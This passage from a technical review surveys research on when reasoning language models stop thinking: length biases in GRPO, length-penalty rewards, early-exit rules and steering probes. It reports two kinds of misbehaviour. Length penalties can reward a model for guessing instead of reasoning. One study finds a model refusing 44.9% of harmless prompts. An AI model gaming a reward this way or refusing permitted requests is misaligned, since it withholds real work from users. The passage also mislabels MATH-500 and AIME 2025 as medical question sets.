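| Right | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Right | 10,000 | +0.0001 |
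| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −0.0001 |

Training thus favours shorter responses among the correct ones and longer responses among the incorrect ones. A long incorrect response gets a weaker correction per token than a short one.

Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the group's standard deviation, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both the standard and modified versions of GRPO. Responses grew longer with both versions while the reward was rising, but after the gains slowed, they kept growing only with standard GRPO. The modified version also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks. Some of the lengthening that researchers have taken for deeper reasoning may therefore come from the formula. The comparison doesn't show how much, because both divisions were removed at once.

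*RL in Name Only* (2025) supports the explanation with a different training method. A model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right responses. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that the effect should also grow with the difficulty of the training questions, since harder questions produce more wrong attempts.

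The practical effect of this bias is less clear. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), right and wrong attempts roughly balance within a GRPO training step, so the bias has little effect there. In GSPO, a related algorithm, right attempts dominate and the same division makes responses shorter. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction makes updates noisier. The correction also removes the slight preference for short right answers, so it does not make a model stop once it has solved the problem.

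### Putting a price on tokens

The obvious remedy is to subtract a cost for length:

r = y − λL/Lₘₐₓ

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens, Lₘₐₓ is the token limit and λ sets the price. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, two attempts would score as follows:

| Attempt | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 8,000 tokens | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.1 | −0.2 |

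With the larger penalty, λ = 2, the short wrong answer scores higher than the long right one. This happens whenever the wrong answer is shorter by more than Lₘₐₓ/λ, which is 5,000 tokens for λ = 2. It can't happen for λ = 1, because the difference would have to exceed Lₘₐₓ, and no attempt is longer than that.

Even then, the reward can train a model to guess, because the model doesn't know in advance whether a long attempt will succeed. Suppose 8,000 tokens of reasoning solve a hard question 60% of the time and a 500-token guess is right 10% of the time. With λ = 1, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for reasoning and 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 for guessing.

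He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3 models with the λ = 1 reward. Qwen3-1.7B's responses became shorter at every level of difficulty. Qwen3-4B's also became shorter at first, without losing accuracy, but later in training its wrong answers became so much longer that the average length rose again. The researchers suspect that continued pressure damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, leaving incoherent text. Rewarding longer responses didn't produce deeper reasoning either, since the extra length came with more repetition.

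Other rewards spare the long right answers. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compare several, including these two:

RLOO-LP: r = y(1 − α·σ(z))

ALP: r = y − βL·max(a, 1/G)

In RLOO-LP, z is how many standard deviations longer the response is than the average right answer to the same question, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Wrong answers get a reward of 0, so when α is below 1, every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one. In ALP, a is the share of the G attempts that were right. With 16 attempts, the penalty per token is 16 times as large on a question the model always solves as on one it solves once or never.

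Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with these penalties at various strengths. In both mathematics and programming, accuracy was often highest at an intermediate response length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Qwen3-1.7B did about as well without a penalty as with the best one.

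The best thinking length is also longer for a majority vote over many answers than for a single answer. When the researchers sampled many answers to each question, the most common answer kept getting more accurate as the model thought for longer, even at lengths where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen. Individual answers varied more at those lengths.

### A price that can change sign

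CARE, a reward proposed by He and colleagues, penalizes or favors length depending on the question. During training, the model attempts each question 16 times, and the software compares the accuracy of the eight shortest attempts with that of the eight longest. Longer attempts lose points if the short ones were more accurate and gain points if the long ones were. In a tie, only correctness counts.

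On four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 52.7% accuracy and 11,078 tokens before training, and 57.4% and 6,907 tokens after training with CARE. Training on correctness alone reached 54.8% with 7,767 tokens, so it accounts for about four-fifths of the reduction in tokens. The 6,144-token limit during training, roughly half of what the original model used on these tests, probably caused much of that reduction.

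CARE can also fail to discourage overthinking on easy questions, where it is most obvious. If all 16 attempts at a question are right, the two halves tie and CARE doesn't penalize length. The researchers had found that length mattered mostly on questions the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so they concentrated on those. But on questions the model nearly always solves, accuracy has little room to vary, and wasted tokens still cost money.

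### Training on shortened traces

A reward can favour short attempts only if the model produces some. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, sampled 500 answers to one mathematics problem from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation, and answers below 1,000 tokens were extremely rare. Their method, Just-Enough Thinking (JET), creates short examples from the model's own traces:

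1. The model writes complete attempts at a question.
2. The software cuts them at a series of points and adds a sentence saying that the model has enough information to answer.
3. The model writes an answer after each cut.
4. Training uses both the complete and the shortened attempts.

Short solutions from another source could look very different from the model's normal output and destabilise training, but here the model wrote nearly all of the text.

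Each right answer earns a length reward in addition to the usual rewards for correctness and format. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

r = δ + α(1 − δ)(ℓₘₐₓ − ℓ)/(ℓₘₐₓ − ℓₘᵢₙ)

Here ℓ is the attempt's length, and ℓₘᵢₙ and ℓₘₐₓ are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct attempts at the question. With α = 1 and δ = 0.2, correct attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens get rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. Wrong attempts get nothing, so a short wrong answer can't score higher than a long correct one. But a lucky guess from a trace cut too early still gets the full reward.

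In the version presented at ICLR, Han, Huang and colleagues (2026) report as their main result that JET raised the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's accuracy on OlympiadBench from 47.0% to 51.6% while shortening its responses by 46.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without shortened traces or a length reward, shortened responses by 24.2% and left accuracy at 46.6%. JET's two additions therefore account for the gain in accuracy and roughly doubled the reduction in length.

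### Learning to propose a stopping point

*ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines training with an exit rule. It first trains a classifier on Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces to predict whether forcing the model to answer early would give the same answer as full reasoning. The classifier uses features of the token probabilities, including how confidence is changing and how often the leading answer has switched.

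The second stage teaches the model to mark points where it could stop reasoning. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence and ask the model for an answer. Where that answer matches the trace's final answer, they insert a special stop token, up to five times per trace. If the final answer was wrong, they tell the model the correct answer, let it continue to a corrected solution, and add the stop tokens to that version.

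Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for proposing to stop at good points. Whenever the model writes the stop token, the software requests an answer and checks it against the answer key. It cuts the attempt at the first correct answer, and the reward combines correctness, format and how early that answer came. This stage therefore favors stopping where the model can answer correctly, rather than where it has reached its own final answer, which was the standard in fine-tuning.

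In use, the model doesn't have the last word. When it proposes a stop, the classifier has to give a score of at least 0.9 before the software ends the trace. These are averages over two sets of medical questions, MATH-500 and AIME 2025:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 74.7% | 3,727 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.9% | 4,799 |
| Original model with the classifier | 73.3% | 1,508 |
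| Fine-tuned to propose stops | 73.6% | 1,787 |
| ESTAR | 74.2% | 1,290 |

ESTAR's main reported reduction, from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, is measured against a model whose responses had grown longer through ordinary training. ESTAR's responses are about a quarter as long as that model's and about a third as long as the original Qwen3-8B's.

Most of that reduction comes from the classifier alone, which lowers the average to 1,508 tokens without any change to the model. The rest comes mainly from MATH-500, where the average fell from 2,019 tokens with the classifier to 635 with ESTAR. But Wang and colleagues generated their fine-tuning traces on MATH-500, so familiarity with the problems may explain part of the drop. On AIME 2025, ESTAR used more tokens than the classifier alone (3,788 against 3,045) and solved one more problem out of 30, which accounts for almost all of its advantage in average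 accuracy.

### Deciding before there is anything to judge

A model could save even more tokens by not starting a trace when it doesn't need one. Software can already skip the trace by supplying an empty, closed one, as in the non-thinking modes of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. It is difficult to know when to do this, because the decision must be based on the question alone, whereas an exit rule can also use the reasoning so far.

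In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing exit rules could still choose between thinking and answering directly when given only an empty or placeholder trace. A wrong choice can greatly reduce accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation scored 47.5% with thinking and 19.2% without.

FlashThink, which asks a separate model whether the reasoning so far is sufficient, never skipped thinking, which is reasonable because there was no reasoning to judge yet. Asking the distilled model to state its own confidence led it to skip thinking on 76.8% of MATH-500 problems, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 82.6%. DEER kept accuracy at 93.2% but skipped thinking on only 8.4% of the problems and saved less than 5% of the tokens. Even this result is optimistic, because Tan and colleagues picked DEER's thresholds by hand after seeing the results.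 For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best rule sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

Skipping thinking may not save many tokens, even when it is the right choice. The 32-billion-parameter distillation used slightly more tokens on MATH-500 with an empty trace than with thinking. The researchers suspect that the model restarts its reasoning when forced to skip it, and they cite a similar finding about QwQ-32B.

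AdaptThink trains the model to make the choice. Its reward, measured against the original model's average on the same question, is:

A = δs + y − ȳ

Here s is 1 if the model closes the trace immediately and 0 otherwise, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ȳ is the original model's accuracy on the question. The bonus δ is how much accuracy the developer will give up for a direct answer. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on a question when it thinks, as the original model was. With δ = 0.05, training favours answering directly if direct answers are right 87% of the time, but not if they are right 80% of the time.

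At first the model would never skip thinking by itself, so training would have no direct answers to reward. The software therefore forces the first token during training. Half of the attempts begin with the end-of-thinking token and half with a word such as "Alright". These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter distillation:

| Questions | Thinking skipped | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
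| GSM8K | 99.6% | 87.9% → 91.0% | 682 → 309 |
| MATH-500 | 76.6% | 90.2% → 92.0% | 3,674 → 1,875 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.3% | 53.5% → 55.6% | 10,306 → 8,599 |

The model clearly learned to think more often on harder questions. It also got better at answering without thinking. The original model scored 85.1% on GSM8K when forced to skip thinking, and the trained model scored 91.0% while skipping it almost every time. Part of AdaptThink's success therefore comes from making the decision easier, which the exit rules that Tan and colleagues tested could not do.

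The trained model moved little of the skipped reasoning into its visible answers. On the questions where it skipped thinking, 4.2% of its answers contained words such as "wait", compared with 0.9% for the original model when forced to skip thinking. The trained model's answers averaged 426 tokens, and the original model's averaged 341.

### A different standard or shorter traces everywhere

If training only taught a model to write less, it should shorten responses to easy and hard questions by about the same proportion. If the model became better at recognising a finished answer, the cuts should be larger on questions where the answer settles early. As a rough test, this table uses figures from Han and colleagues to show how much shorter responses were with JET than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This comparison separates the effect of the stopping method from that of training in general.

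| Questions | Qwen distillation, 1.5B | Qwen distillation, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27% | 44% |
| MATH-500 | 33% | 23% |
| AMC | 32% | 12% |
| OlympiadBench | 29% | 5% |
| AIME 2024 | 23% | 5% |

The smaller model shortened everything by roughly the same proportion. The larger one was much more selective, but it also cut some useful reasoning from the easy questions, and it scored 86.1% on GSM8K, compared with 90.1% after ordinary training.

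Both methods trained the models only on mathematics, and the larger model's tendency to stop early largely disappeared on unfamiliar subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, its responses averaged 5,530 tokens with JET and 5,485 with ordinary training, with accuracies of 52.5% and 51.0%. On MMLU, its responses were only 5% shorter with JET, though its accuracy was five points higher. The smaller model's responses were 9–16% shorter with JET than with ordinary training on the three benchmarks covering unfamiliar subjects.

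After AdaptThink training, the 7-billion-parameter model skipped thinking on only 16% of MMLU questions, a smaller share than on mathematics. Training barely changed its accuracy (63.4% before, 63.6% after) but shortened its responses by 32% on average. Unless the skipped questions had unusually long traces, skipping explains at most half of that reduction, so the model must also have shortened its thinking on the other questions. The steady average accuracy may mask losses like those Dong and colleagues found with AdaptThink on MMLU-Pro.

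A more direct test would compare how confident a model is in its provisional answer when it stops, before and after training. Response length doesn't measure this, because a model that works more concisely may stop at the same confidence as before. SAGE-RL provides more direct evidence, since its models stopped sooner after first writing the correct answer, but that doesn't show how confident they were.

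AdaptThink's bonus gives the clearest evidence that training can shift a model's standard for when to skip thinking. Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation with several values of the bonus, δ. With no bonus, the model skipped thinking on 70.4% of GSM8K questions and 50.0% of MATH-500 problems, but on only 0.2% of AIME 2024 attempts, and it scored 34.8% on AIME. With a bonus of 0.1, it skipped thinking on 83.5% of attempts at the same AIME questions and scored 26.7%, below the original model's 29.4%.

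## What counts as good enough for a reasoning model

The bonus in AdaptThink's reward sets an explicit standard for "good enough". A model trained only to give correct answers has no such bonus, yet it still stops thinking. Research on human and machine decision-making describes two rules it might be following. It could stop at the first acceptable answer, or when further thinking is no longer worth the extra computation.

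### The first acceptable offer

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon describes a person selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. The seller sets an acceptance price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon called this price the "aspiration level", a term he borrowed from psychology, and later called the strategy satisficing. The seller doesn't need to estimate what future offers might bring.

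Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises during the search when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so the search eventually ends.

A reasoning model's successive offers are its provisional answers. DEER is a satisficing rule because it usually stops at the first provisional answer with confidence above 0.95.

### The gain from another thousand tokens

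The other approach compares the benefit of more thinking with the resources it uses. *Learning to select computations* (2017), building on Russell and Wefald's 1991 work, defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computations involved. The reasoner stops when no further computation has positive value.

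Suppose 1,000 tokens carry a penalty of 0.03, so they are worth writing only if they raise the probability of a correct answer by more than three percentage points. The table shows the model's confidence on two questions. We assume the model is well calibrated.

| Tokens so far | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | |

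On the easy question, the satisficing rule with an aspiration level of 0.9 stops the model when its confidence is 0.95. The gain rule stops it there too, because the next 1,000 tokens would raise confidence by only 0.02. On the hard question, confidence never reaches 0.9, so the satisficing rule lets the model continue until it hits a token limit. But the gain rule stops it at once, because the first 1,000 tokens would add only 0.02.

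Simon's appendix connects the two approaches. If the seller knows how likely each future offer is, the best acceptance price on any day is the price the seller can expect to get by waiting and acting optimally afterwards. An aspiration level set this way already accounts for the value of continuing. But setting it requires almost complete information about future offers, which Simon thought people usually lack. His more realistic seller starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

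Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, apply the same reasoning to language models. The value V of an unfinished trace s is the larger of two quantities:

V(s) = max{A(s), E[V(s′) − λΔL]}

A(s) is the probability that an answer given now would be right, s′ is the trace after one more step, ΔL is the number of tokens in that step, and λ is the penalty per token. The expectation E is over the steps the model might write next. The example uses λ = 0.00003, which is within the range that Ehab and colleagues tested.

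They prove that even the best fixed confidence threshold can do arbitrarily worse than this rule. For example, suppose one question starts at a confidence of 0.6 and would reach 0.95 after 1,000 tokens, while another starts at 0.5 and stays there. Only the first benefits from more thinking, but no fixed threshold continues it alone. A threshold of 0.5 or lower stops both at once, one between 0.5 and 0.6 stops only the first, and a higher one lets both run.

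Their own method trains a small stopping policy to maximise accuracy minus a penalty for tokens used. It shortened responses by 20–60% with little loss of accuracy. When they trained the policy from scratch with a low penalty, it got stuck continuing to the end almost every time, so they had to start with a higher penalty and lower it gradually.

### When confidence jumps

In the example, the gain rule is based only on the gain from the next 1,000 tokens, so it fails if confidence stays at 0.10 for 3,000 tokens and jumps to 0.90 at 4,000. The first 1,000 tokens add nothing, so the rule stops the model immediately, although continuing to 4,000 tokens would raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.80 for a penalty of 0.12.

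*Selecting Computations* (2012) describes this problem for reasoning in general. A rule that looks one step ahead tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. The paper also proves that whenever such a rule continues, the optimal rule does too, so only its decisions to stop are in doubt.

Scalena and colleagues' commitment boundaries show that confidence often rises abruptly, but the one-step rule can still work when it does. If the jump were equally likely at every step, the chance of it coming next would be enough to apply the rule. The rule fails when several steps have to be finished before any of them helps, as in a calculation that gives no answer until the last line.

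Looking further ahead requires a forecast, because confidence may be 0.10 both in a trace that is about to succeed and in a hopeless one. In the example, spending 4,000 tokens is worthwhile if the jump has more than a 15% chance of happening, since 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2025) trained a small add-on to a reasoning model to predict the expected reward for different amounts of further thinking. Using these predictions to stop unpromising traces took up to 26% less compute than fixed token limits, with the same accuracy.

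### Four possible standards

A reward for correct answers alone amounts to a token price of zero, so researchers have to find out from the model's behavior what makes it stop. The evidence bears on four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | The model stops when | What we should then observe |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | it is confident enough in its answer | traces end soon after confidence reaches its final level |
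| Stable answer | its answer has stopped changing | the end-of-thinking token is more likely where the answer will last |
| Planned length | it has thought for about as long as the question seemed to need | the question alone predicts the length, and events in the trace change it little |
| Habit of checking | it has done its usual checks | checks continue after they have stopped being useful |

More than one could be true, and different models could have different standards.

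### A level of confidence

Jayabahu and Adeleke estimated when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation became confident. Its confidence levelled off after a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the same traces ran to a median of about 3,700. In another 13% of traces, confidence never levelled off within 16,000 tokens. If the model stopped late because it required very high confidence, its confidence should keep rising until near the end. The 1,650 figure may be too low, because Jayabahu and Adeleke found that a confidence estimate based on the answer's first token can be high before any real reasoning.

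On balance, the extra thinking reduced accuracy. Stopping each trace at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%. Later reasoning lost a correct answer on 21.0% of problems and gained one on 5.1%. Finding the best moment requires hindsight, and some of the losses may come from traces that never finished.

Wrong traces fit the confidence hypothesis better. Hosseini and colleagues found that on competition problems these traces were more than twice as long as correct ones, as we would expect if the model keeps searching for an acceptable answer. A gain rule would often have stopped them sooner. Some of the traces that Cheng and colleagues studied ended with the model abandoning the search and settling for an answer, which resembles the falling aspiration level in Simon's account.

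Steering experiments give mixed results. Cheng and colleagues shortened traces by raising confidence in three larger models, but Jayabahu and Adeleke found no such effect in theirs. They did shorten traces by steering along a different direction, which they call the halt vector. It is the average hidden state after the probability of the correct answer's first token reaches 0.9 and stays at or above that level, minus the average hidden state before that point.

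At layer 6, the correlation between steering strength and trace length was −0.60 for the halt vector and +0.09 for the confidence direction. At layer 18, the correlation for the halt vector was −0.82. Moderate steering with the halt vector at layer 18 shortened traces by 31%, but accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%.

The halt vector is almost unrelated to the confidence direction, but confidence could still play a role because the vector's definition depends on the probability of the answer. The vector also separates late positions in a trace from early ones, so pushing along it may simply make the model write as it does near the end of a trace, as Jayabahu and Adeleke acknowledge.

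### A stable answer

Brown and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B's probability for the end-of-thinking token reflects how stable its answer is. They measured this probability at 17,899 points in 498 MATH-500 traces, mostly paragraph breaks and sentence ends before words such as "wait". They then checked how well it separated points where the provisional answer was correct and stayed correct from all other points. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

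| Predictor | All points | Points with equal token counts | Equal token counts, answer currently correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's stopping probability | 0.532 | 0.507 | 0.495 |
| Number of tokens so far | 0.618 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stopping probability after training | 0.831 | 0.807 | 0.695 |

The original model's stopping probability barely predicted whether a correct answer would last, and the number of tokens so far predicted this better. This is the most direct evidence against the stability hypothesis, but the target combines stability with correctness, so a stable wrong answer counts as a failure. The test also uses only points before the end of the trace, so it leaves out the moment when the model stopped.

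The last row comes from a version of the model that Brown and colleagues trained to use stability as its standard. They used 1,000 traces on 50 problems to teach it to raise the probability of the end-of-thinking token wherever the answer would no longer change and to lower it at earlier points. A penalty kept its other predictions close to the original model's. On MATH-500, the average response fell from 4,829 tokens to 2,904, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. The standard worked less well on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, where the model used 49% fewer tokens but lost 3.7 points of accuracy.

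### A length planned from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that a model plans how long to think before it starts. They trained a linear probe to predict the length of the reasoning trace from the hidden state just before the first reasoning token. On MATH problems, the correlation between predicted and actual lengths was 0.84 for one distilled model and above 0.8 for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

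A probe could predict length without detecting any plan. MATH problems come in five levels of difficulty, and harder ones take longer. If a hidden state reflects how hard the question looks, it will predict length even if the model decides at each token whether to stop. Xu and colleagues found that the first hidden states predicted length poorly on most of their tasks.

Sheng and colleagues also built a steering direction from the difference between the average hidden states for hard and easy questions. Adding it made most of the models think longer, and subtracting it made them think less. These are the average numbers of thinking tokens on GPQA-Diamond, with accuracy in parentheses:

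| Model | Strongest push to shorten | No steering | Strongest push to lengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distillation, 7B | 1,022 (5.7%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
| Qwen distillation, 14B | 886 (15.4%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
| Qwen distillation, 32B | 266 (17.4%) | 5,882 (55.8%) | 7,274 (54.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

Steering meant to lengthen reasoning made the 14-billion-parameter model think less. Guessing would score about 25%, so the very low scores in the first column suggest that strong steering does more than end the reasoning early.

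The direction acts partly through the end-of-thinking token. Steering towards shorter traces raised that token's score much more than the scores of randomly chosen tokens. Sheng and colleagues then multiplied the token's score directly, which either had little effect or disrupted the output. They concluded that changes in the score are a result of planning rather than its cause. But multiplying by 2 raises a positive score and lowers a negative one, so this was a poor substitute for steering.

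The timing of the steering matters most for the planning hypothesis. Sheng and colleagues steered at every layer and every position, so the model was steered again with each token. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* steered along a difficulty direction only before the reasoning began, and the length didn't change. The two studies used different models and directions, but together they suggest a continuing influence on length more than a plan the model makes once and then follows.

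Two other steering studies also show that internal directions can control response length, without showing that the model fixes that length in advance. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) changes length with a direction for fast or slow thinking, which it usually applies at every token. *ThinkEdit* (2025) derives a length direction from 1,000 grade-school problems and shifts every layer along it.

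Even when a model's decision can be predicted early, the length of its reasoning can still vary. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used a model's hidden states, before any reasoning, to predict whether it would call an external tool. Steering the model against that decision usually made its reasoning longer, with arguments against the new choice or attempts to justify it. The question stayed the same, so the extra length came from changing the model's internal state.

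### Progress through the trace

A model might instead track how far it is through its reasoning. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) trained a linear predictor on two DeepSeek-R1 distillations. It uses each token's last-layer hidden state to estimate the token's relative position in the trace. They then shifted the hidden states toward greater predicted progress. In one example, the model had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. The original trace was unfinished after 2,048 tokens, while the steered one reached the correct answer, 720, in 806 tokens.

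Eisenstadt and colleagues applied the push after the last attention layer, so it didn't change the information the model stores about earlier tokens. The push therefore works much like raising the scores of some next tokens by fixed amounts and lowering the scores of others. That could shorten a trace whether or not the model normally uses an estimate of its progress to decide when to stop.

The progress signal is also fairly coarse. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided traces into ten equal parts and trained probes to predict which part the current hidden state came from. The best probe for Qwen3-4B was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, it was right only 21.2% of the time. Adding hidden states from the question didn't help. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues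 warn that such probes may partly reflect the number of tokens so far and the usual length of a trace, rather than progress towards a solution.

In another test, the models continued several times from the same unfinished trace, and the remaining length varied. If they had strictly planned the length, these continuations would have ended at about the same point. The models could still have a rough expectation of length that they revise as they reason.

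### A habit of checking

A reward for correct answers alone can teach a model to check its work even when it doesn't need to. A model with this habit should waste the most compute on easy questions. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that models use 5 to 20 times more compute on simple tasks without becoming more accurate. It attributes most of the waste to repeated verification and unnecessary exploration.

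The start of this waste can be detected from the model's hidden states, even though the model keeps reasoning. *ROM* (2026) compared the last 20 tokens of useful reasoning with the first 20 redundant ones in 61 of Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 responses. A probe on the hidden states told them apart with a ROC-AUC of 0.928 and an accuracy of 85.9%. A classifier that used only the words reached 63.4% accuracy, and position alone gave chance results. The probe may be detecting the start of a check, since finishing a solution is different from starting to verify it.

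A habit should also be easy to change without affecting the model's ability to solve problems. Jayabahu and Adeleke fine-tuned the distilled model on only 24 problems, training it to reproduce the internal effect of the halt vector once it could already give a correct answer. Its reasoning traces on five benchmarks became about 24% shorter, with accuracy within about two points of the original. On AMC problems, the same training with the confidence direction shortened traces by only 2%, compared with 24% for the halt vector. Training with the halt vector shortened traces more on problems where the original model did more unnecessary reasoning. These results fit the habit hypothesis, but a small amount of training could also have lowered a confidence threshold.

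However, checking isn't completely automatic. Boppana and colleagues found fewer reconsiderations in DeepSeek-R1's confident traces than in its others. A checking habit that weakens as confidence rises fits the evidence better than a fixed routine or a strict confidence threshold.

### Why a successful exit rule doesn't reveal the standard

A learned exit rule shows that information useful for stopping is available, but not that the model uses it to stop. For example, Brown and colleagues found that stability was a good standard to train on, even though the original model's stopping probability hardly reflected it.

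Training can also add information that wasn't there before. Brown and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the same stability labels and left the language model unchanged. The classifier reached 90.5% accuracy with 4,038 tokens, while the language model they had trained reached 94.4% with about 2,900. The classifier may have been too weak to extract everything in the original hidden states, or training may have taught the model to represent stability better.

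The four hypotheses often predict the same stopping point. By the end of a typical trace, the model is confident, its answer has been stable, it has written about as much as it usually does on such questions, and it has checked its work. An exit rule based on any of these could save tokens. To find out which one affects when the model stops, researchers would have to change one while holding the others constant, then measure the probability of the end-of-thinking token. For example, they could compare traces with the same length and answer stability but different levels of confidence.

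### Enough thinking to refuse

For some requests, thinking enough means deciding whether to refuse rather than finding a correct answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied how reasoning models make this decision, testing Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones.

For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether the majority in each set refused or complied. The outcome was the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where thinking changed the outcome, it made gpt-oss-20b refuse more often and the other three models comply more often. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

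A probe on the hidden state of the first thinking token also predicted refusal, with a ROC-AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. The token itself was far less informative. As with the length probes, this accuracy may partly reflect how obvious the right response is.

To see how early the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues cut traces at five points and sampled eight final responses from each. If q is the share that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

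4q(1 − q)

The measure is 1 when the responses split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Its average was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point. The measure alone can't establish this, because it would also be low if all the responses complied at one cut and all refused at a later one.

Their analysis of individual sentences gives better support. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one switch between arguing for refusal and arguing for compliance. The researchers sampled 100 responses before and after each switch and found that 71–92% of the switches had no significant effect on the outcome. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed.

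An exit rule could therefore cut much of this thinking, usually without changing the outcome. But agreement with full reasoning is a poor standard here. With full reasoning, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, which came from deliberately difficult test sets, and gpt-oss-20b refused 44.9% of the harmless ones. A label like LearnStop's would mark stopping as safe in all of these cases, because full reasoning also fails.
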